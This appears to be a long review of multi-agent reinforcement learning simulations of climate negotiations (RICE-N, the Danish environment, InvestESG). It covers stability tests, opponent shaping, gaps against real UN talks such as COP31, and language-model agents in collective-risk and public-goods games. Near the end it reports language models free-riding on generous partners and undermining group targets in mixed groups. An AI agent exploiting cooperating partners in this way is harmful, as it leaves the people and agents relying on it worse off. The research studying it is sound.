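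That figure does not show what the countries were doing. They would get a joint payoff of 1.472 if both cut by 0.4, which is too little, or if both cut by 0.8, which is too much. Both pairs can be ordinary Nash equilibria under conditional commitments, since both leave each country better off than no deal. A mix of runs that reached cuts of 0.6 and runs that reached no deal could also produce the same average. Heitzig and colleagues report that the outcomes were not strong Nash equilibria, so the two countries could have improved on them together.

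Their attempt to fix this with temporary altruism had a clear rationale. They replaced each country's reward with

(1 − a) × own payoff + a × average payoff of all countries

and lowered a from near 1 to 0 during training. In the two-country game without negotiation, a country with this reward does best at a rate of 0.3/(1 − a/2). That is 0.6 when a is 1, 0.4 when a is 0.5, and 0.3 when a is 0, so the countries would slide back to their selfish rates as the altruism faded. Under conditional commitments, an agreement at 0.6 remains an equilibrium for selfish countries, so they could in principle have stayed there.

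None of the schedules the team tried for lowering a significantly improved the final reward. They thought the learning algorithm might be at fault and suggested retrying with a better one. They also noted that the altruism, combined with some protocol changes, tended to make the countries more ambitious. This is cooperation in the first sense only, because the countries mitigated more without a clearly higher reward.

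They tried one more change to help countries choose among the many possible agreements. After all the countries had submitted offers, each could replace its preferred offer with a kind of average of the others' preferred offers. If every country did so, they would all agree on that average.

### Differences between runs and between teams

Before researchers used learning agents, they solved RICE by optimal control, which calculates the best path of savings and mitigation from the model's equations. Rawat writes that by replacing this solver with learning, RICE-N loses both the "optimality certificate" and reproducibility that does not depend on the random seed. The certificate is a check that the answer is optimal under the model's assumptions. A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, including the starting weights of its neural networks. Training runs with different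 seeds may give different answers, even though anyone who solves the same equations should get the same one.

The loss is visible even with a single agent. Rawat trained two popular algorithms, PPO and DDPG, ten times each on a standard economic problem in which a household decides how much to consume and how much to invest. Dynamic programming gives a near-exact answer, with an average return of 45.86, which makes it possible to measure how close each algorithm came. PPO averaged 45.82, while DDPG averaged 45.17 and varied more between runs.

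The climate simulations use few runs, only three per setting in the Danish experiment and five per test in the one by Marjou and colleagues. With three runs per setting, even if two settings were equally good, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs under a given setting beat all three under the other. The improvement under the low fine in the Danish experiment is convincing mainly because of its size. The worst run with the fine beat the best run without it by 2.3, which is more than the spread within either group. There is no such gap between the runs with the high fine and those with the medium fine.

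Negotiation seems to make results less repeatable. In Marjou and colleagues' RICE-N runs, the standard deviation of the total reward was 0.5 without negotiation and 3.4 with it. The larger spread could arise because negotiation creates many possible outcomes and each training run ends in a different one, but slow or noisy learning could also cause it.

Results also differ between teams that use the same simulator. Without negotiation, warming in RICE-N was 5.8 degrees for Marjou and colleagues but 4.43 for Renting and colleagues. This gap of nearly 1.4 degrees is larger than the 1.23 degrees by which Renting and colleagues' club lowered warming when members could defect.

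Random seeds are unlikely to explain the gap, since Marjou and colleagues' five training runs varied by only about 0.2 degrees. The teams may have used different versions of the code, different settings or very different amounts of training. A protocol's effect is therefore meaningful only when measured against a baseline the same team trained in the same way. Even then, a poorly trained baseline can make a protocol look better or worse than it is.

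### How to test whether an agreement is stable

The most direct test of stability is a best-response test. The researcher freezes the trained policies of all countries except one, then trains a new agent from scratch in that country's place. If the new agent gets a higher reward than the original, the original policies were not an equilibrium. A frozen policy no longer learns, but it still reacts to other countries' actions, so it can punish the new agent if it learned to do so during training. The new agent also has an easier task than the original agents had, because the other countries' policies no longer change.

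In the plain two-country game, a newcomer facing a partner whose cut is frozen at 0.6 should learn to cut by 0.3 and gain 0.027. If the frozen partner offers to cut by 0.6 on condition that the average cut is 0.6, the newcomer should find no better option than accepting. The newcomer must be free to change its offers as well as its emissions, especially in RICE-N, where the mask means that a country can avoid being bound by an agreement only by refusing it.

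A profitable deviation proves that an agreement is unstable, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence of stability, because the newcomer may have learned badly. Researchers should therefore train several newcomers and report the largest gain. Gains measured this way are lower bounds on what a deviator could gain, since an imperfect newcomer can't do better than the best possible deviator. Rawat incorrectly describes them as upper bounds.

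Economists already run this test on other simulations. Rawat describes how Curry and co-authors tested a model with 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a government by training single agents against frozen versions of the others. The open-economy version had several distinct outcomes that were approximately stable. The test is therefore practical with more agents than the 27 in RICE-N.

Rawat also ran an experiment that shows why reward is a poor substitute for measuring how much a deviator could gain. Rawat used two methods to train a large population of identical agents to move along a line while staying close to the crowd. The setting was simple enough to calculate the best deviation instead of training a newcomer to find it. The first method had a higher average return than the second (−1,021 versus −1,187), but its population was further from equilibrium, since a deviator could gain about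 87 against it and only 60 against the other.

None of the papers by Moll-Elsborg, Marjou, Renting, Heitzig and their colleagues reports a best-response test of learned climate policies. In the Danish experiment, the lone deviator and all the other agents followed fixed policies, so its gain shows that equal effort is unstable without fines but is not evidence about the learned policies. For the 2025 version of RICE-N, neither the abstract by Zhang and colleagues nor Rawat's summary mentions such a test. Rawat calls Zhang and colleagues "deliberately non-committal" about what kind of equilibrium their agents reach.

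An agreement may hold when any one country deviates alone but still fail when several change their policies together, for example when two countries committed to 0.4 both move to 0.6. To test for this, a researcher would change the policies of a group of countries at once and check whether every member gains. The four Danish countries form only 11 groups of two or more, so testing them all is realistic, but the 27 regions of RICE-N form more than 134 million.

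Treaty theory suggests a way to narrow the search. Grabisch and colleagues start from any coalition and follow which countries join or leave until the coalition stops changing. A simulation could do the same with trained agents and test only the groups that form along the way. Renting and colleagues proposed starting with the joint exit of the highest-output members and their trading partners, but did not run the test.

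Agents may also depend on the partners they trained with. In the example with rates of 0.55 and 0.65, a country that learned to do less in one run would fail to reach a deal with a country that learned to do less in another. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues could check for this without new training by moving a country from one of their three runs into another, but neither they nor the RICE-N teams of 2023 report trying it. If rewards fell sharply after the move, the agents would have learned a convention that works only within their own group.

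Comparison with a solved game is the only one of these tests that a climate-negotiation team has clearly run, and the learners fell short. Other teams could repeat it by shrinking their own simulators. In the Danish environment, each country has 81 possible combinations of climate measures in a year, so two countries have 6,561 joint combinations in a single year. A computer could try all of these under every possible agreement. Researchers could then check whether PPO finds the equilibria before using it for 70-year simulations.

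### Learners that take other learners into account

Heitzig and colleagues wanted RICE-N's agents to anticipate how the others would learn next, which would give an agent a reason to keep making a good offer until the others learned to accept it. Competition rules prevented the team from changing the algorithm. Such methods already existed under the name opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence how others learn.

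*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides these methods into two families. The first began with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which an agent calculates how its behaviour will change its opponent's next update and adjusts its own update accordingly. LOLA requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule, relies on very noisy calculations, and accounts only for immediate effects. The second family treats influencing the opponent as a separate learning problem. Its agents observe how others respond over many rounds of learning, so they can aim for long-term effects.

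The closest application to climate negotiations concerns companies and investors instead of countries. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator called InvestESG, which by default has five companies and three investors. The companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk over 100 years, and the investors choose which companies to fund. At the original settings, mitigation was so ineffective that even investors who cared about almost nothing else did not change the outcome. Duque and colleagues made mitigation 70 times as effective to create a conflict between private and common interests.

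Their method, Advantage Alignment, changes how an agent evaluates its actions. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the critic expected. Leaving out some details, the method replaces an agent's own advantage with

own advantage + k × own past advantages × other agents' advantages

where k sets the strength of the effect. Suppose an action costs an agent 1 and benefits the others by 3, and k is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the action scores −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3, or 2, and the agent learns to repeat it. If they add up to −2, the action scores −4 and the agent learns to avoid it. The agent thus learns to help others when things have gone well for it and to withhold help when they have not.

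Duque and colleagues also show that the method makes agents more cooperative early in training, when the critic tends to underestimate rewards. Past advantages are then usually positive, so the method reinforces actions that help others. This effect fades as the critic improves. It closely resembles the temporary altruism that Heitzig and colleagues tried, except that the rule for responding to others remains after the altruism has gone.

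Over ten training runs, the Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than any of the PPO agents. Training PPO agents on the sum of everyone's rewards did not work as well. With more than two companies and two investors, these agents failed to find the best outcome, perhaps because the summed reward no longer showed which results came from each agent's own actions.

It is less clear that Advantage Alignment overcame free-riding. We would expect free-riders to spend too little on mitigation, but Duque and colleagues found that ordinary PPO agents spent too much. Advantage Alignment reached the same final climate risk with less spending by mitigating when it mattered most, so some of its success may come from better timing.

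Research on opponent shaping remains active. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) looks for new learning rules for it, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) studies agents that infer what sort of partner they have as they interact. The main climate-negotiation experiments still use ordinary A2C and PPO learners.

Better learning algorithms would make missed deals easier to interpret, but the agreements they reach would need the same stability tests. Opponent shaping influences partners while they learn, so an agreement may depend on that influence. In Duque and colleagues' experiment, all the companies using Advantage Alignment shared one neural network, so the results do not show how such a company would fare against one trained separately to exploit it.

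## What real negotiations contain that the simulations leave out

Even if country agents reached a stable agreement, they would do so under rules no government faces. In the UN climate process, countries choose their own targets, make joint decisions by consensus and are free to leave.

### How the UN talks work now

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years. Each country reports on its progress, experts and other governments review the reports, and all countries periodically assess their combined progress. The agreement obliges countries to submit pledges but not to fulfil them, and it sets no fine for falling short. A country can leave a year after giving notice.

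Moll-Elsborg and colleagues acknowledge that real negotiations differ from their paired offers. The Paris Agreement relies on transparency, reputation and reciprocity instead of central sanctions. The closest setting in their experiment is the one without fines, where free-riding persisted. That result doesn't predict what will happen under Paris, because the simulated countries lacked most of the pressures that are supposed to make the agreement work.

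Experiments with people also give some reason to doubt those pressures. When Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested pledge-and-review in a laboratory game in 2016, the review affected players' pledges more than their actual contributions.

The latest annual climate summit, COP31, took place in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Nearly 200 countries take decisions there by consensus, so any one of them can block agreement (The New Indian Express, *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31*, 2026). Turkey and Australia, which presided jointly, proposed a political statement called the Antalya pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours. It lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The previous summit to end without a deal that everyone adopted was Copenhagen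 in 2009 (Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun, *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal*, 2026). Countries did agree on 36 other agenda items, by the presidency's count (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*).

Some of the vetoes in Antalya came from countries that wanted more action. In the unequal two-country game, by contrast, B wants to do less and would veto every common mitigation rate, because each one leaves it worse off than no deal.

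Repeated talks can make this rational. Suppose the two identical countries could agree today on a rate of 0.4, which gives each 0.736. A country that rejects the deal loses 0.015 in this round. If the rejection leads to a deal at 0.6 in later rounds, the country gains 0.012 in each, so two such rounds more than make up for the loss. A learning agent could discover this in principle, but it would have to accept the loss many times before seeing the gain. The pact was also a political statement that did not set any country's emissions, so its opponents may have lost little by rejecting it.

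Countries at the UN talks also bargain in blocs. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) describes meetings on the last night between the presidency and groups such as the Arab Group, the African Group and the Alliance of Small Island States. The article blames the EU and relies on unnamed sources, and its publisher, the Third World Network, is an advocacy group. Other reports put more weight on the omission of fossil fuels from the text.

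If the 27 regions in RICE-N bargained as six blocs, they would exchange 30 offers per step instead of 702, and only ten could bind each bloc. If untrained agents accepted half of all offers, the chance that a bloc had to mitigate at the top level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, compared with 93 percent for a single region. Much of the apparent success of the bilateral protocol could therefore disappear. Modeling each bloc as a single agent would still leave out disagreements among its members. According to Chatterjee and Kung, small island states and least developed countries were on both sides of the fossil fuel dispute.

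The paired offers in RICE-N have a counterpart in real negotiations. Benac and colleagues drew on interviews with frontline negotiators and on studies of humanitarian talks and climate conferences, and concluded that real agreements rarely come from a single round of bargaining and usually develop through repeated meetings between two parties or in small groups. RICE-N includes such meetings but leaves out the final session in which everyone must consent.

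### Governments that also bargain at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game on two levels in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A government bargains with other governments abroad and with legislators, industries and voters at home, and an agreement has to be acceptable at both levels. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that would win approval at home.

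A country agent negotiates with other countries but doesn't need its legislature to ratify the deal. In the original two-country game, both governments prefer any common mitigation rate between 0.3 and 0.9 to no deal. Suppose country A's legislature is close to heavy industry and gives mitigation costs one and a half times their normal weight. It would ratify only rates below 0.5, which rules out the best joint rate of 0.6. If it gave costs double weight, it would reject every deal. Leaving out ratification can make agreements look easier than they are. The effect may be small, though, since a deal just below 0.5 still achieves almost 90 percent of the possible gain.

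A difficult legislature can also strengthen a negotiator. If A can credibly say that its legislature won't approve a cut above 0.5, B might still agree to cut by 0.6, since B would get 0.730, compared with 0.721 without a deal. A would then get 0.763, more than the 0.748 it would get if both cut by 0.6. Adding domestic politics to a simulation could change both whether there is a deal and who gains from it.

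The United States shows how much ratification can matter. In 1997 its Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the following year but never submitted it to the Senate. In standard RICE-N, by contrast, the action mask enforces whatever a region accepts.

Governments also change. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that it is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027. It sent no official delegation to COP31 or to the summit before it. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that US lawmakers and governors attended anyway and promised that the country would rejoin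 the agreement. They had no power to make that happen, because President Trump still controls foreign policy.

In the simulators, each country's reward formula stays the same throughout a run, which leaves out changes of government that alter a country's goals. Suppose that two countries cut by 0.6 and that each will return to 0.3 for good if the other does. A patient country keeps the deal, because it would soon lose more from retaliation than it gained by cheating. But suppose the partner may also elect a government that abandons the deal permanently and without warning. If the chance of this is above about 29 percent per round, even a country that does not discount the future at all does better to abandon the deal first. A RICE-N step lasts five years, so each one includes at least one American presidential election.

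Researchers could test this with little effort by changing one agent's reward formula at random dates. The effect would probably be smaller in the Danish environment, where past cuts last, than in RICE-N.

States, cities and companies can also limit the damage when a national government withdraws from a deal. Renting and colleagues point out that groups of American states have stayed committed to climate action through regional carbon markets. Suppose a deal raises a country's rate from 0.3 to 0.6, and such groups account for half of the increase. If the national government withdraws, the rate falls to 0.45 instead of 0.3, and the country's partner loses 0.027 instead of 0.054. A model with one agent per country cannot represent this, and probably exaggerates how much a single election changes emissions.

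### Hidden information, reputation and words

RICE-N's agents can see one another's capital and mitigation rates. Heitzig and colleagues object that real governments may know these figures only roughly and after a delay, and that countries may misreport them.

If countries had private information, they could gain by lying about it. Suppose the two identical countries ask an adviser to calculate the best joint plan from their reported costs, and B overstates its costs by a third. The plan then requires 0.6 from A but only 0.45 from B. B gets about 0.768, while A gets 0.721, exactly what it would get without a deal. B can therefore exaggerate by up to a third before A has a reason to reject the deal.

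Poor information also weakens punishment. In the two-country game, a fine just above 0.027 protects a deal at 0.6 only if inspectors detect every violation. If they caught only a quarter of violations, the fine would have to exceed 0.108. Mistaken accusations could also lead two honest countries to retaliate against each other.

Countries can dispute how many of them support a proposal. Chatterjee and Kung's sources said that the EU had claimed that 130 countries backed a plan to move away from fossil fuels, while the groups that opposed it included more than 100 developing countries. With fewer than 200 countries taking part, at least one of these counts must be too high.

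The Danish environment partly captures reputation, since agents could learn to distrust a country that breaks its word, but that distrust can only affect climate decisions within a single simulated run. A real government's record can also affect its dealings on trade or security, so it has more to lose by breaking a climate promise. *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that the American lawmakers in Antalya hoped to rebuild their country's credibility. In a 2006 laboratory experiment by the biologist Manfred Milinski and co-authors, people invested substantially more in climate protection when others could see what they gave. Simulations that leave out these wider benefits of a good reputation may make free-riding look more attractive than it is.

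Agents in the simulations exchange numerical offers, but the dispute in Antalya was largely over wording. The presidency first left out fossil fuels, then added a veiled reference to phasing them out, which did not win over the opponents. Vague wording sometimes lets governments with different aims sign the same text, which could make agreements more common than in a simulation but also less meaningful. The simulators also leave out persuasion, because no argument can change an agent's reward formula. Heitzig and colleagues suggest letting agents negotiate in ordinary language, but ask whether the agents would understand each other's commitments correctly.

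### Money and technology

Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations at COP31, named climate finance and fossil fuels as the two obstacles to a deal. Many developing countries criticised the lack of progress, including the failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation. Neither simulator includes side payments, so neither can reproduce this dispute.

A selfish donor would gain nothing by paying for another country's flood defences unless the recipient cut its emissions in return. Money for adaptation would therefore work as a side payment in a negotiated exchange.

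Technology transfer can work without any exchange. Suppose A gives B a technology that reduces B's cost coefficient γ from 0.3 to 0.2. B's self-interested mitigation rate rises from 0.3 to 0.45, and A gains 0.027 from the reduced warming. A would gain the same amount from a full agreement at 0.6, but here B has no incentive to cheat because the higher rate is in its own interest. If the transfer costs A less than 0.027, a selfish A would offer it without asking for anything in return. Technology transfer might therefore reduce emissions even where every negotiation protocol fails.

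### The threat of catastrophe

Climate damage rises smoothly with temperature in both simulators. A sudden catastrophe would create a different game, which researchers have studied extensively with people.

Milinski and co-authors ran the best-known version in 2008. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account. If the account reached €120 by the end, all players kept the rest of their money. If it did not, they all lost the rest with a probability that the researchers had announced in advance. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities:

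| Chance of loss if the group fails | Each player keeps if all pay €20 | Expected amount if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 90 percent, paying is in each player's own interest if the others pay their share, because the group fails without the last €20. Half of the groups still failed, although success was worth five times as much as paying nothing. Many players did not trust one another enough to reach the target.

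In 2011, Alessandro Tavoni and co-authors used a similar game with a 50 percent risk. Five of ten groups succeeded when the players were equal, but only two of ten did when some players started out richer than others. When players could announce non-binding pledges, seven of the equal groups and six of the unequal ones succeeded. These results suggest that talk may matter more between unequal players, though with only ten groups in each condition, the differences could be due to chance. The Danish experiment would miss such an effect because its countries are identical and its damage is smooth.

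Adding a catastrophic threshold to a simulator could turn free-riding into a coordination problem, and agreements might then hold without fines. But in a 2012 experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, groups that knew the exact threshold usually avoided catastrophe, while groups that knew only a range usually failed. Real negotiators face similar uncertainty, since nobody knows the exact temperature at which an ice sheet becomes unstable.

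Learning agents would also have an unfair advantage in such a game. They could learn where the threshold lies by crossing it in thousands of training runs, whereas real governments cannot start again after a catastrophe. To make the test fair, a researcher would have to move the threshold between runs.

### Mediators and other proposed additions

Heitzig and colleagues propose adding an agent that represents an international body. It could recommend agreements, check whether countries report truthfully, and estimate whether they can comply, but it could not enforce anything. In their example, a country has agreed to a mitigation rate of 12 percent. The other countries could use information about its internal situation to estimate its chance of meeting that rate, then offer help or adjust its obligations.

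A mediator could help countries choose between several good agreements. Under conditional commitments, for example, two countries can miss a deal because each holds out for the equilibrium in which it cuts by 0.55 and the other by 0.65. A mediator could toss a coin and recommend one of the two equilibria to both. Each would do best to follow the recommendation if it expected the other to, and their average payoff would be about 0.747 instead of 0.721.

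Mediation would not help if no agreement were acceptable to everyone. Turkey and Australia already mediated in Antalya by consulting countries and drafting compromises, but Bowen concluded that the parties had "unbridgeable red lines". The UN's climate secretariat nevertheless plans to mediate more, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026). It will advise the presidencies more closely on negotiating strategy and look for obstacles throughout the year. The reforms keep the consensus rule, though some had demanded that it be dropped.

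Heitzig and colleagues leave open how to train a mediator and how to keep it neutral. It could learn from records of past simulated talks, or train alongside the country agents as an observer. For domestic politics, they suggest sub-agents with their own interests, such as lobby groups or factions in parliament. They tested none of these additions. Each sub-agent would need a reward formula, and the weights chosen for the coal industry or the finance ministry might determine the result in advance.

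*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis* (James Rudd-Jones, Mirco Musolesi and María Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) sets out a broader programme. Researchers usually use climate simulations to evaluate existing policy proposals, and the paper suggests adding learning agents that search for good policies themselves. It identifies several unsolved problems, including how to define rewards, handle large numbers of agents, track how uncertainty spreads between linked models, and validate the results. More detail makes most of these problems harder, so adding every missing feature to RICE-N could produce a simulator that nobody can train properly or interpret.

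### Models that are not meant to predict

A simulation can reasonably leave out parts of real negotiations, because it can isolate one mechanism without predicting what any government will do, much as the two-country game isolates free-riding. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues take this position and claim only that their results support qualitative statements about mechanisms. If they had added elections, lobbyists and hidden costs, they could not have told whether a change in the fine or something else had altered the agents' behaviour.

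This defence works well for the finding that a small fine reduces free-riding. The explanation is simple, also holds in the two-country game, and assumes only that countries dislike paying fines. The defence works less well for the finding that a large fine discourages ambitious promises. If agents promise less because random choices during training sometimes trigger the fine, the experiment has isolated a mechanism that does not apply to governments.

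Moll-Elsborg and colleagues also hope that their framework will help assess "how countries may respond to agreement mechanisms before they are adopted". Even that modest kind of prediction needs evidence about real countries. At the least, researchers should check whether a finding still holds when they change the omitted features one at a time. Benac and colleagues' negotiation games illustrate the risk of skipping this check. None of the several negotiating methods they compared was best in every kind of game. Which one looked effective depended on features such as how far the players' interests aligned and whether partial progress towards a goal counted.

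### Testing a simulation against Kyoto and Paris

To test a simulation against history, researchers would give country agents the costs, damages and political constraints that governments faced in a past negotiation, but not its outcome. They would then let the agents negotiate and compare the results with what happened. No published simulation of negotiations between learning country agents appears to have been tested this way.

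Some studies only partly connect their simulations to the real world. Renting and colleagues compared the warming under their protocols with standard scenarios, and found that the 2.09 degrees under their club protocol was close to the warming in a middle-of-the-road scenario. But scenarios are projections, not observations, and countries can behave very differently and still produce the same temperature. Renting and colleagues themselves recommend calibrating RICE-N's regions to actual states. Benac and colleagues based their games on position papers from an exercise, not from the UN talks. Banihashemi and colleagues did compare a model of two learning blocs with historical emissions, but the blocs could not negotiate.

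The Kyoto Protocol would be a harder test than it sounds, because people disagree about what happened. Its targets were legally binding on the countries that ratified it, and it had a penalty, though a weak one. Renting and colleagues, however, describe it as voluntary and without sanctions, and say that most developed countries missed their targets. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen concluded in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part from 2008 to 2012 had complied, although nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with emission credits from elsewhere. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew.

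Reproducing the high rate of compliance would prove little. Emissions in Eastern Europe had collapsed with the communist economies after 1990, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions elsewhere, so even agents that ignored the treaty might meet their targets. A simulation would be more impressive if it predicted which countries stayed out and how deeply the others agreed to cut.

The Paris Agreement offers more data, because nearly 200 countries have had several rounds in which to submit pledges. Researchers could fit a simulation to the first round and test how well it predicts the later ones. Its predictions would also have to be more accurate than those of a simple rule, such as assuming that each country continues its existing trend. The Danish runs start in 2016, so their first ten years already overlap with the real record, but their four simulated countries are identical and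 have no real counterparts.

Researchers could start with the laboratory games, because their rules are exact and their results are known. Six PPO agents could play Milinski's game at each of the three levels of risk. If the agents reached the target every time at 90 percent risk, they would be better at coordinating than the students were, and a simulation built on them could make agreements look too easy. If they never reached it, the simulation could make agreements look too hard. Students playing for €40 are an imperfect substitute for governments, but they are people who have to decide whether to trust one another, as negotiators do.

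## What the simulations show about cooperation between AI agents

Companies increasingly let AI agents act for people in settings where the agents share a budget, computing power or another resource. A climate game can test how well such agents cooperate, even if they don't resemble governments.

### What a climate game tests

The classic test is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players sees at once whether the other cheated, and can punish the cheat alone by not cooperating in the next round. A climate game is harder in several ways:

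- It has many players, so an agent that retaliates by emitting more also harms those that kept their word.
- The harm from a broken promise builds up over decades.
- Agents have to work out which deal to make, as well as whether to keep it.
- Some agents lose much more from failure than others, so an equal deal may not suit everyone.

The delay also slows learning in a climate game, so an agent that fails to cooperate may not have learned what its choices do. Benac and colleagues add that RICE-N ties negotiation to the mechanics of one climate economy, which makes it hard to tell which feature of the bargaining caused a result.

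A simulator may also lack the dilemma it is supposed to contain. In the 2023 version of RICE-N, deep emissions cuts lowered rewards even when every region made them. InvestESG, the simulator of companies and investors, may have had a similar fault. Hou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that companies spent more on mitigation when investors valued their environmental scores. Duque and colleagues found no such effect at the original settings. One possible reason is that Hou and colleagues fixed the random seed for climate disasters throughout training, which made the disasters more predictable, while Duque and colleagues did not.

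Duque and colleagues also measured the "price of anarchy", which is the highest possible total reward divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. It was close to 1, which suggests that cooperation had little to add, but subtracting the same amount from every reward changes this ratio without changing the incentives. In the two-country game, which is a clear dilemma, the ratio is 1.496/1.442, or 1.04. If each country's output were 0.5 instead of 1, it would be 1.12.

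Researchers haven't agreed on a score for cooperation either. One useful scale sets 0 at the total reward when everyone defects and 1 at the total when everyone cooperates. On this scale, the learners that Heitzig and colleagues trained on the two-country game score about 0.5. The RICE-N regions trained by Marjou and colleagues score below 0, because negotiation reduced their total reward. The Danish agents have no score, because nobody has calculated their best joint plan.

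### Other testbeds

Agents that train together can develop habits that work only among themselves. Melting Pot, a collection of games from DeepMind, tests for this by letting agents practise in a game's environment without limit, then having them play with agents they did not meet in training. The agents under test form the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the collection with about 85 test scenarios, and Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded it to more than 250 in *Melting Pot 2.0*.

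The tested agents are scored on their own average reward, so they could do well by exploiting trusting strangers. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also recording the strangers' rewards, which would reveal such exploitation.

InvestESG measures how companies respond to long-term risk and to pressure from investors. Hou and colleagues also let companies "greenwash", or buy a better environmental score without reducing climate risk. The companies soon stopped greenwashing, apparently because the investors had not yet learned to reward high scores. When the team programmed one company to greenwash throughout, that company attracted investors. The low level of greenwashing may therefore be an artifact of learning. Country agents similarly stop making good offers because no other agent has learned to accept them.

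Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Promises are not binding, so players need to persuade others and judge whom to believe. In 2022, Meta reached human-level play by combining a language model with a planning module, as Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) recount in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. But players compete for the same territory, so alliances are often temporary. A variant called Welfare Diplomacy tests cooperation directly.

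GovSim is the closest of these testbeds to a climate game for language models. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had models share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. In the fishery, agents privately choose their catches and then talk. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each month indefinitely. If they take 15 tonnes each, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to only 50, which is too little to repeat the catch.

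*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that most models overfished because they did not work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. GPT-4o did best. More models succeeded when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

| Testbed | Agents | Main ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| RICE-N and the Danish environment | networks trained from scratch | making and keeping deals with delayed benefits |
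| Melting Pot | networks trained from scratch | cooperating with strangers |
| InvestESG | networks trained from scratch | responding to long-term risk and investor pressure |
| Diplomacy | people, or a language model with a planner | persuasion and judging promises |
| GovSim | language models | restraint and agreeing on fair shares |

### Language models in a climate dilemma

Most AI agents now in use are language models. They have learned about fairness, climate change and the Prisoner's Dilemma from their training text before they play any game, while a PPO agent starts with random behaviour and learns only from its reward.

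Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five language models in the collective-risk game that Milinski and co-authors ran with students. Six copies of a model replaced the students in each game. As in the original, each player had 40 units, and the group's target was to have 120 units in the climate account after ten rounds. The team ran ten games at each of 11 levels of risk, from 0 to 100 percent.

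| Model | Average paid per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff (best possible: 25.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98 percent | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100 percent | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70 percent | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2 percent | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100 percent | 5.0 |

At every risk above zero, all the models except Grok contributed close to 20 units, an equal share of the target. The students, by contrast, reached the target more often as the risk rose. Four models also contributed at zero risk, when missing the target has no penalty. We would expect a PPO agent to stop contributing there, because every unit it contributes lowers its reward.

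The standard prompt did not give the players a goal. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered, payments at zero risk fell from 18.0 to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But both still paid about 20 at 10 percent risk, even though a group does better on average at that risk by paying nothing. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 at 10 percent and 20.1 at 90 percent. Strong risk aversion could explain paying at low risk, but not at zero risk.

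The models free-rode on generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 when grouped with five copies of Grok, which contributed far more than necessary. This matches the MARL results, although these models did not learn to free-ride by trial and error during the experiment.

Cooperation was fragile in groups that mixed models. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If the other five players each pay exactly 20, the account then ends at 118, which is 2 short of the target. When missing the target carries a 90 percent risk of losing the remaining money, Qwen saves 2 units but its expected payoff falls from 20 to 2.2. A test that uses only copies of one model would not reveal this weakness in mixed groups.

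### Punishment and rewards

A public-goods game compares more directly with the Danish fines. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute to a common fund, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. With all seven in one group, a copy got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

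Before contributing, players chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or use to reward and punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave another player one token, while each token spent on punishment took three away from the punished player.

| Player | Average contribution | Free-riders (5 tokens or fewer) | Punishments per reward |
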